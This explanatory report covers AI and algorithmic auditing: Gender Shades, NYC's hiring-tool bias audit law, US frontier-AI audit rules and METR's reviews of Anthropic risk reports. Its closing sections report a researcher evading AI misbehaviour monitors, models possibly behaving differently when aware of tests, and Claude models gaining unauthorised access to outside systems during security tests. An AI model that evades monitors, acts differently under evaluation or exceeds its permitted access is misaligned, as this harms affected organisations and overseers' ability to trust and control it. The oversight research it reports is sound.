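Very little of this work was open to inspection. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven linked to any documentation and four to actual results. Several said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from sharing. Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA thought companies would not accept audits without pressure from regulators, lawsuits or reputational risk. She said that "right now, we only have reputational risk", and only sometimes.

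### Companies that improved after an outside audit

In at least one case, the threat to reputation seems to have been enough. Gender Shades, the audit that later led NIST to measure demographic differences in face recognition, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that sells Face++. The products classified faces as male or female. The auditors had no contract with the companies, and they published the error rates side by side with each company's name.

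In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test after all three companies had released new versions, and added two companies that the first audit had not named. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women, the group for whom the software had performed worst.

| Company | First audit (published 2018) | Second audit (published 2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
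| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

None of the three original products had an error rate above 1% for lighter-skinned men, so the companies had plenty of room to improve for other groups, and they made much of that improvement. This is the best evidence against the view that audits need legal force. The auditors could not see inside the software or punish anyone, but Megvii still cut its error rate by about 30 percentage points.

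It is less certain that publicity caused all of the improvement. Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon and Kairos only once, so the audits don't show whether those two had also been improving. Both audits also used the same photographs, and a company could have made its product better on those faces than on others.

The result may not carry over to other kinds of audit either. Anyone with an account could send photographs to these products, and wrong answers were easy to spot. The likely remedy, training on more varied faces, also improved the product the companies were selling. Outsiders can't run this kind of test on the software that scored the bookkeeper's CV, because they never see the scores. For a frontier developer, fixing a fault might mean delaying a release, which could cost far more than bad publicity. Birhane and colleagues warn that companies can easily ignore outside auditors who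 lack standing or publicity.

Raji also worked on both surveys, and Buolamwini on one of them. Much of the evidence about what audits achieve therefore comes from a fairly small group of researchers.

### Accreditation, payment and legal protection

Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, because companies pay the firms that check their accounts. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after the fraud came to light. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, a group that works on AI legislation, cites the collapse to show how much an auditor's reputation is at stake. The case supports at least as well the conclusion that reputation is not enough to prevent bad audits, since Andersen was a famous firm and approved the accounts anyway. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting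 Oversight Board, which registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them.

A similar board for AI could catch lenient auditors whom their clients do not want to expose. But its inspectors would need standards to apply, and in the 2022 survey only 7% of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. Respondents also ranked accrediting auditors among the three least important of 13 regulatory proposals. O'Neil feared that officials would define audits too narrowly in law. Opinion may have shifted since then, and people who run audit firms now call for rules. They stand to gain, because accreditation also keeps out cheaper competitors.

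Accreditation would not change who pays the auditors. A regulator could instead collect a levy from developers and assign the auditors itself. Illinois already has part of this arrangement, because its new law lets a state agency charge large frontier developers for the cost of running the scheme, as Levi and colleagues explain. If six developers each paid $2 million into a fund and the agency assigned auditors at random, no developer could drop an auditor for writing a harsh report.

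The agency would still have to know which auditors were competent. The Home Office had no client to please when it cancelled visas, and it still relied on voice evidence that it couldn't check. Auditors might also be lenient with a company in the hope of getting consulting work or a job there. A government that depends on a developer's models could also want a favourable report.

Uncommissioned auditors have the least to gain from pleasing a company, but they take legal risks. A journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the biggest barrier was probably the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law. Collecting public data from a website on a large scale often breaks the site's terms of service, and prosecutors might treat the breach as a crime. One federal court had ruled that research into algorithmic discrimination did not violate the act, but in 2022 the courts were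 still divided.

An explicit exemption for good-faith research would remove much of that risk, though lawmakers would have to prevent data brokers from using it. The exemption would do little for anyone who wants to examine an unreleased model. Employees may be the only people outside management who know about a problem with such a model, and the Illinois law forbids developers from retaliating against covered employees who disclose violations.

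### Current rules for frontier AI

The main American rules for frontier developers still leave the choice of auditor to the company.

| Rule | Who appoints the auditor | Who sees the report | What a bad result triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company | A committee of the company's own board | The committee should make sure the company fixes the problem |
| Illinois, audits from 2028 | The company, subject to rules on conflicts of interest | The attorney general and a state agency; the public gets a redacted copy | Recommendations, and possibly a lawsuit by the attorney general |
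| California's SB 53 | No audit required; the company chooses any outside evaluator | The public sees the company's own summary | Nothing automatic; the attorney general enforces the law |

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's term for AI, on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord says companies should set up internal controls on their frontier models, have an internal team check them, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and form an independent board committee to receive the reports. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police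 yourselves."

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their controls, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are any agreed standards to check, and the companies will be judged against their own standards, as Google was in its privacy assessments. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

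The accord also leaves "independent" undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't specify who is qualified to do the work or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, another could hire a firm with no ties to it, and both would have kept their promise. Desai is right about the gap, though she runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules.

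Illinois is stricter. Its auditors must have relevant expertise and be free of specified conflicts of interest, according to the law firm Cooley's guide, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, from the law firm McDermott, adds that an auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, which may not depend on the audit's result. This removes the most direct financial incentive to give a favorable report. But the developer decides each year whether to rehire the same firm, so an auditor's future fees can still depend on what it reports.

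The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain any deviation. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state. A bad report carries no automatic penalty. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would take in $3 million in about half an hour. Even these penalties depend on the state's willingness to sue, and New York City has done little to enforce its own audit law for hiring tools.

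Private lawsuits may worry developers more. Cooley warns them that an audit's findings could become evidence in court, and suggests that they review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some documents confidential. The risk of creating evidence could lead a company to fix problems before the audit, but it could also make the company want a report that contains very little.

Neither California's SB 53, passed in 2025, nor New York's RAISE Act requires an independent audit. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that SB 53 relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies power to verify their claims. They also think California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, so for now the state may find it hard to verify those claims.

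In September 2026 California added two laws about AI auditors. The first became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The office of its sponsor, Senator McNerney, describes a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations", starting on 1 January. CIO Dive reported that the second, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. According to the Transparency Coalition, nobody may offer or carry out an AI audit without registering. Such a ban needs to exempt academics and journalists, who would otherwise need the state's permission to do the kind of audit that has led to the most change. Virginia has only asked a commission to recommend how to license auditors, and its legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

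Congress has passed no audit rule for frontier AI. Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three main proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, so a developer could not choose all of its own examiners. A blocked release could cost a developer far more than Illinois's $3 million.

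## Do compulsory bias audits detect discrimination? The evidence from New York

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) call it the first law anywhere to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms. So far the audits look like a poor way to detect discrimination. Employers decide whether the law applies to them, and auditors often lack the data for a reliable result. The law also doesn't require employers to change anything after an audit, however bad the result is.

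### Which tools count

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to help employers decide whom to hire or promote. A tool counts only if it replaces a person's judgement or "substantially assists" it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them.

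The software that rejected the bookkeeper would need an audit, because her employer interviewed everyone who scored 70 or more and nobody else. Another employer might use the same software but give its score 30% of the weight, a recruiter's reading of the CV 40% and a work sample 30%. That employer would not need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether an audit is required, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision.

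Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Work* that the definition also leaves out formulas whose weights a person sets by hand, even if the weights are meant to discriminate. They read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules and found that vendors had lobbied for narrow definitions. Civil society groups, including some of the researchers' own, often asked DCWP to remove the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. DCWP kept the test, as industry wanted.

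The duties fall only on employers and employment agencies. Most of them lease their tools from vendors based elsewhere, over whom the city has little power.

### What an audit must measure and publish

An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor review it every year. The auditor compares men with women, racial and ethnic groups with each other, and combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Asian women. Including the combinations is a strength of the law, since separate comparisons can hide bias.

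For each group, the auditor calculates the selection rate, which is the share of applicants the tool moves forward, and the impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the rate for the most selected group. DCWP (2023) described these calculations as consistent with federal guidelines, which also contain the four-fifths rule.

When a tool only produces scores, the auditor uses a scoring rate instead of a selection rate. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample. This can hide a disparity at the employer's actual cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the selection rates are 15% and 5% and the ratio is 0.33.

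The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. According to the human resources association SHRM, the summary includes the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios, and must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. Auditors may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the sample, but according to JD Supra they must still report its numbers and rates. The employer must also tell candidates that it uses the tool. It doesn't have to offer a human review unless another law requires one, so a worried applicant's only alternative may be not to apply.

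Local Law 144 doesn't prohibit any audit result. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, because the city didn't write the four-fifths rule or any other threshold into the law. The employer might still be liable under discrimination law, which other agencies enforce. DCWP can fine employers $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for failing to carry out the audit, publish it or give notice.

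### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Many applicants don't state their race or sex. Auditors report how many there were but leave them out of the ratios, which can make a result look much more certain than it is.

Suppose a tool selects 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to one group, and the group selected most often has a selection rate of 0.5. The first group's rate is 0.4, so its impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. Now suppose there were another 50 applicants whose group was unknown, and all of them belonged to the first group. If the tool rejected them all, the group's selection rate would be 40/150, or 0.27, and its ratio would be 0.53. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 90/150, or 0.6, and the ratio would be 1.2. A published ratio of 0.8 could therefore hide serious adverse impact, or the fact that the group did better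 than every other.

More generally, if a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and the group membership of x other applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x). Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) used this formula in *Auditing the Audits* to test published audits. They held the top group's rate fixed, which simplifies the calculation, though the unknown applicants could change that rate too.

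The range narrows when the auditor knows more about the 50 applicants:

| What the auditor knows about the 50 applicants | Lowest possible ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 1.20 |
| Half belong to the group | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| The tool selected 20 and rejected 30 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the ratio is lowest if all 30 rejected applicants belonged to the group and none of the 20 selected ones did (40/130 divided by 0.5). An employer should know whom its tool selected, even if it doesn't know their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues want laws to make auditors report selection rates for applicants whose race or sex is unknown, as well as the range of possible ratios.

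### What 116 published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the ACLU, searched for audits from July 2023 to November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because they knew of no public register and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one kind of job. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500 list of the largest US companies had published an audit. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, though the law may not cover much of that software.

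In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons of racial groups or combinations of race and sex, and none from comparisons of men and women alone. Among the sets of results with a low ratio, 41% showed a non-White group with a rate less than four-fifths that of a White group.

Some of these low ratios are probably due to chance. Suppose a tool gives every applicant the same 50% chance of selection. It will select seven or fewer people from a group of 20 about 13% of the time, which puts the group's ratio below 0.8 if the highest selection rate is 50%. In a pool of 1,000 applicants, 20 is the smallest group that the auditor must include. An audit contains many such comparisons, so even a fair tool may well produce a low ratio in at least one of them.

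Audits can also be falsely reassuring. In 83% of them, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and several audits had more applicants with missing data than without. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.8 if every applicant with missing data belonged to the group being checked. This can't be true of every group at once, so they also assumed that these applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as applicants whose race and sex were known. This lowered the figure to 28%. Both figures include ratios that only might be below 0.8, so the true share may be smaller. But the second assumption may understate the problem, since the research they reviewed suggested that people with missing data are unlikely to resemble everyone else.

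Auditors may use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the test data consisted of fake scores from a random number function, so the audit did not measure how the tool treats real applicants. Another set of test data gave every group the same selection rate.

Three-quarters of the reports used real applicants' data, but auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose one employer has 9,000 applicants, half of them women, and uses the tool to select half of each sex. A second employer has 500 men and 500 women, and sets a cut-off that selects 250 of the men and 125 of the women, so its own impact ratio is 0.5. Pooling the two employers' data gives a ratio of 0.95, which the second employer can post on its website. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data in a report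 came from the employer that had posted it.

They also found "silent duplicates", identical results that seem to come from the same analysis. For example, JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports that appear to share some results. All four covered tools from HireVue, which had oversold its earlier voluntary audit. Pooled data could be an innocent explanation, but the reports didn't make clear whether data had been pooled.

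Auditors calculated impact ratios differently. Under the law's definition, a ratio can't be above 1, but 54% of audits contained at least one that was, generally because the auditor hadn't used the most selected group as the baseline. Two tools in the sample looked for signs of cheating, so being "selected" was bad for the applicant, and reading their ratios in the usual way would have been a mistake.

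Some of the companies involved still treated the audits as proof that the tools were unbiased, a practice known as audit-washing. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" even though demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no audit by that firm in which a tool had failed.

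### Employers that published nothing

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both. Many students clicked through more than a dozen pages without finding anything.

Wright and colleagues warn against concluding that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit may not use a covered tool, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. It may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. Some employers may have sent their notices by email or posted their report where it is hard to find on a large website. Others may have done the audit and decided to hide it.

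Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law. So they can't calculate the compliance rate. The 18 published audits would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but 9% if 200 did. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool wasn't covered.

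The study took place only months after enforcement began. Its sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell University graduates, and employers of warehouse staff or shop assistants might have behaved differently. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

Wright and colleagues found that only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, while the later study found that 53% of audits had at least one low ratio. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, but the results are closer than they look because the first figure counts ratios and the second counts audits. The 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues found contained about 30 ratios each. If low ratios were scattered at random at a rate of 9 in 386, about half of all sets of 30 would contain at least one.

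Employers may also have published mainly the good results. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also knew of an employer that had taken down a report showing two groups with ratios below 0.8. If half of 100 audited tools had a low ratio, and employers published all the good audits but only a tenth of the bad ones, only five of the 55 published audits, or 9%, would show a problem.

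The law gives employers a financial reason to hide bad audit results. At the maximum of $1,500 a day, the fine for hiding one audit for a year is about $547,500. An employer that thinks it has a 1% chance of paying that fine faces an expected cost of about $5,500. If publishing a bad ratio adds two percentage points to the chance of losing a $5 million discrimination case, the expected cost of publishing is $100,000. These probabilities are invented, but Wright and colleagues think lawyers may well advise clients that breaking the audit law is safer.

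### What the auditors said

Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked on audits under the law. Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but thought it ineffective. Their first difficulty was often persuading a client that an audit was worth paying for.

Getting the data was harder because the employer had the legal duty, while the vendor usually had the data and no duty to share it. One auditor called vendors "our only adversarial or third party" and described having to be aggressive with them. Confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers also limited access. Some clients collected no data on race or sex and claimed that their tools therefore couldn't be biased.

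Others guessed the missing demographic data. The rules prohibit inferring an applicant's race or sex, but auditors reported that people still did so, often from applicants' names. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half of Americans are. If 80% of an employer's applicants were actually men, this assumption would distort the rates for both sexes.

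An unscrupulous auditor could make a tool look less biased by choosing which data to test. One auditor said that, acting in bad faith, "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results" from a client's data. The official guidance gave almost no instructions on how to choose a sample. The auditor said they would never do this, but a reader of a published summary would have trouble spotting it if another auditor did.

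The auditors also disagreed about what independence meant. Some thought they could advise a client on fixing its tool and then audit it, while others thought an auditor should only assess. Employers' own staff did some of the early audits, on the grounds that a separate department was independent enough. These are in-house audits by the usual definitions, although the law requires an independent auditor with no financial stake in the outcome.

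Some auditors with published reports did not agree to an interview, and those who did described only the law's first six months. Some of the problems they described may have eased as vendors and employers got used to audits, but Gerchick and colleagues still found missing data and unclear methods in reports published up to late 2024.

### Enforcement up to 2025

DCWP mostly waited for complaints and received few. Applicants who never receive a notice are unlikely to know they have anything to complain about. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the agency's head at the time told the City Council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described its approach as "education-first".

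In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline, and that 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

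DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted results. The city's technology office was available to help with such reviews, but DCWP had made little use of it.

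DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, review audits more thoroughly and consult the technology office. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, and it didn't commit to investigating all of the potential violations. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because all 32 companies in its review had published something, so the review couldn't detect an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing.

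Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, including those with the undisclosed duplicates. DCI would gain from stricter enforcement, though its account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

### Changes in 2026

The agency has since become more aggressive, though perhaps not yet about hiring tools. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, appointed Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the FTC, to lead it. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* describes the first initiatives, which targeted hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still warned employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" under Local Law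 144 for low risk.

By the autumn the agency was paying more attention to AI. Levine gave a speech on the city's strategy, which The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* summarised as enforcing existing laws and strengthening the city's ability to challenge technology companies. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decision-making among the agency's early priorities. The law firm reported that DCWP had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. A larger technical staff could fix some of the failings the Comptroller found, but it wouldn't change which tools the audit law covers or make any impact ratio unlawful under that law.

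Other states have taken different approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups, and has required them to tell employees when they use AI for employment decisions. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires detailed notices but no bias audits. Washington Legal Foundation notes that courts there may still consider an employer's anti-bias testing as evidence in a discrimination case. An employer in Connecticut can therefore benefit from a serious test, whereas publishing an audit in New York may only create legal risk.

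### Which explanation fits

New York's experience best fits the view that the problem is missing consequences. The fines were for failing to publish audit results, DCWP did little to find employers that hadn't published, and the law did not require employers with bad results to do anything about them. The auditors' independence was also a problem, since employers chose and paid them, and a few employers used their own staff.

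But tougher consequences could backfire if they applied only to bad results. If the city fined every employer that published a ratio below 0.8 and still rarely looked for missing audits, more employers would hide their audits or decide that their tools weren't covered. To prevent this, DCWP would have to make hiding an audit riskier than publishing one with bad results.

The case also shows that making someone responsible isn't enough. The law clearly made employers responsible for getting an audit, but it let them decide whether the requirement applied to them. It placed no duty on the vendors, who had the data and could change the tools. An employer that found a low ratio could drop the tool or complain to the vendor, but usually couldn't fix the model.

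Lack of technical understanding explains less of the failure. Calculating an impact ratio takes only a few divisions, and a more skilled auditor would still have lacked the data that vendors withheld or applicants never gave. DCWP did lack expertise, as its missed violations show. But it seldom consulted the technology office's experts, who were available to it, so poor management and tight resources seem to be at least as much of the problem.

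Even if every employer complied, the audits could miss discrimination because they test so little. The law doesn't require them to cover disability, age or pregnancy, so an auditor could follow every rule and never notice that the software penalised the bookkeeper for time off with cancer. A low impact ratio doesn't prove discrimination, and the audits don't check whether a tool picks good employees. One commenter in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that fairness "cannot be boiled down to a simple impact ratio" and that auditors must also consider whether the scores are valid.

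### What defenders can say

An auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues compared Local Law 144 to the first pancake, which comes out badly but makes the later ones better. The comparison has some merit. Before 2023 the public had almost no figures on how commercial hiring tools treated different groups. Critics could find fault with 116 audits because the law had led companies to publish them. Lawmakers elsewhere now know to require a public register and a standard format.

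Audits also had some effects inside companies. Auditors said that clients had begun to document their AI systems and discuss how they used them, in some cases for the first time. One employer told Wright and colleagues that, to comply, it had stopped using its automated tools for jobs in New York. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to do good through this sort of rethinking.

Dropping a tool may not help applicants, though, because recruiters can be biased too. If a tool with an impact ratio of 0.75 replaced recruiters with a ratio of 0.65, going back to recruiters would make hiring less equal. Applicants who read an audit can't make that comparison, because no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for human judgement.

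### Data that would settle the question

Nobody yet knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. Even an improvement in the published ratios can't show that it has, because employers can change which tools they audit, which data they use and which reports they post.

A convincing study would need applicants' results from before and after July 2023, including from employers that use no covered tool or have stopped using one. It would also need a comparison with similar employers outside the city. Suppose the average impact ratio for Black applicants rose from 0.70 to 0.80 in New York and from 0.70 to 0.77 elsewhere. If both ratios would have changed by the same amount without the law, we could attribute 0.03 of New York's 0.10 improvement to it. Groves and colleagues note that federal rules already require employers to keep anonymised demographic records of their hiring, so some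 of this data may exist.

Even equal selection rates wouldn't prove that employers treated equally qualified people alike. Researchers can test this more directly by sending employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in one detail, such as a name that suggests the applicant's race. If they did this before and after an employer adopted a tool, they could also compare the tool with the recruiters it replaced.

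In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the City Council ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. To find out how many employers ignore the audit law, DCWP could also inspect a random sample, including companies that have published nothing. If it inspected 200 employers and found 60 using covered tools without an audit, it could estimate that about 30% of the city's employers were breaking the law, give or take six percentage points. The agency would first have to agree to look for violations that nobody has complained about, which it has refused to do.

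## Does deeper access correct auditors' judgement? The evidence from frontier AI companies

Companies that sell hiring tools in New York often kept auditors away from the data, whereas Anthropic has let outsiders see much more. The nonprofit METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports repeatedly since October 2025, with widely varying access to internal material. If auditors misjudge systems mainly because they see too little, METR's conclusions should have shifted when it saw more.

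In all five reviews in the table, METR reached the same main conclusion as Anthropic, that the risk of a catastrophe was low. But METR's reasons changed, and by the autumn of 2026 it had a lower opinion of Anthropic's monitoring than someone relying on the public evidence would have had.

| Review | What METR saw | Time | Control over publication | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, on sabotage | Unredacted report, internal critique, test data, written answers, interviews | Several rounds of drafts | Anthropic redacted its own report and asked METR to comment on the cuts | Risk low |
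| March 2026, on sabotage | Unredacted report and other material | About four weeks between the report and the review | Anthropic cut five passages from its public report | Risk very low but not negligible |
| May 2026, on automated research | Risk report and a private supplement | About three months after the report | Anthropic kept the supplement private | Risk very low, but the report did not establish this |
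| 20 October 2026, on misalignment | The internal risk report only | A "relatively lightweight" review | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither | Risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| 5 November 2026, on automated research | Private risk report, internal data, about 15 interviews | Eleven weeks | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could say so | Risk low, but the models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

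### The first three reviews

The first report was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help cause a later catastrophe, such as leaving a hidden flaw in code for a later model to exploit. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted draft, a critique by its own stress-testing team and sample data from earlier safety tests. METR also listed the assumptions its judgement would depend on and sent the checklist to Anthropic. It then asked, among other things, how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

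An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones, while the final version lists three and nine. Anthropic had dealt with many of the original problems, which improved the report but didn't change the verdict. METR still thought that the model, Claude Opus 4, could in theory be pursuing bad aims "instinctively", without this becoming obvious in the company's tests. It considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited, but the possibility slightly lowered its confidence.

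METR found the redactions in that first report small and reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that METR had seen an estimate of the increase in computing behind Opus 4, but did not disclose the estimate to them.

METR expressed more doubts in its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR worried that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, and it knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It also said it would have been less confident in its verdict if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

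The May review covered a different danger, that a model could automate research and development in some field and so contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's argument relied partly on a survey of its staff. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company privately gave METR the survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants and some results from monitoring whether AI research was speeding up. METR concluded that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

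METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. In both spring reviews, METR found the company's argument weaker than the company did, and based its verdict partly on evidence that anyone could have obtained.

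### The October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It also argues that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm from known problems. It admits that the models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

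In METR's response of 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

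A low-risk verdict that depends on a model's limited abilities may not hold for the next model. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance that such a model would try, and a 20% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The company multiplies these figures to get an overall risk of 0.1%. An auditor who trusts only the first figure can say only that the risk is no more than 5%. If the next model is 90% likely to be able to cause a catastrophe and the other two figures stay the same, the company's estimate rises to 1.8%, but the auditor's limit rises to 90%.

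In this review, even modest access lowered METR's opinion of one safeguard. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public report, and seeing them led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gives another reason for caution about monitoring. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches for severe misbehaviour by AI agents. Playing a misbehaving model, the researcher got past the existing monitors with modest effort. METR thought the models of the time would find this very hard, because monitors would probably catch them planning it.

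### Safeguards that were not in place

A description of a safeguard doesn't show that the safeguard was active. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

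Anthropic found a fourth incident in August because it was preparing files for METR. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that staff assembling transcripts noticed a set that the first search had missed. One of those transcripts recorded an incident from January 2026. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

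The company discovered that its own search had been incomplete because it had to gather its records for someone else, not because METR spotted anything. This is probably an underrated benefit of access, and an auditor who only reads finished reports can't provide it.

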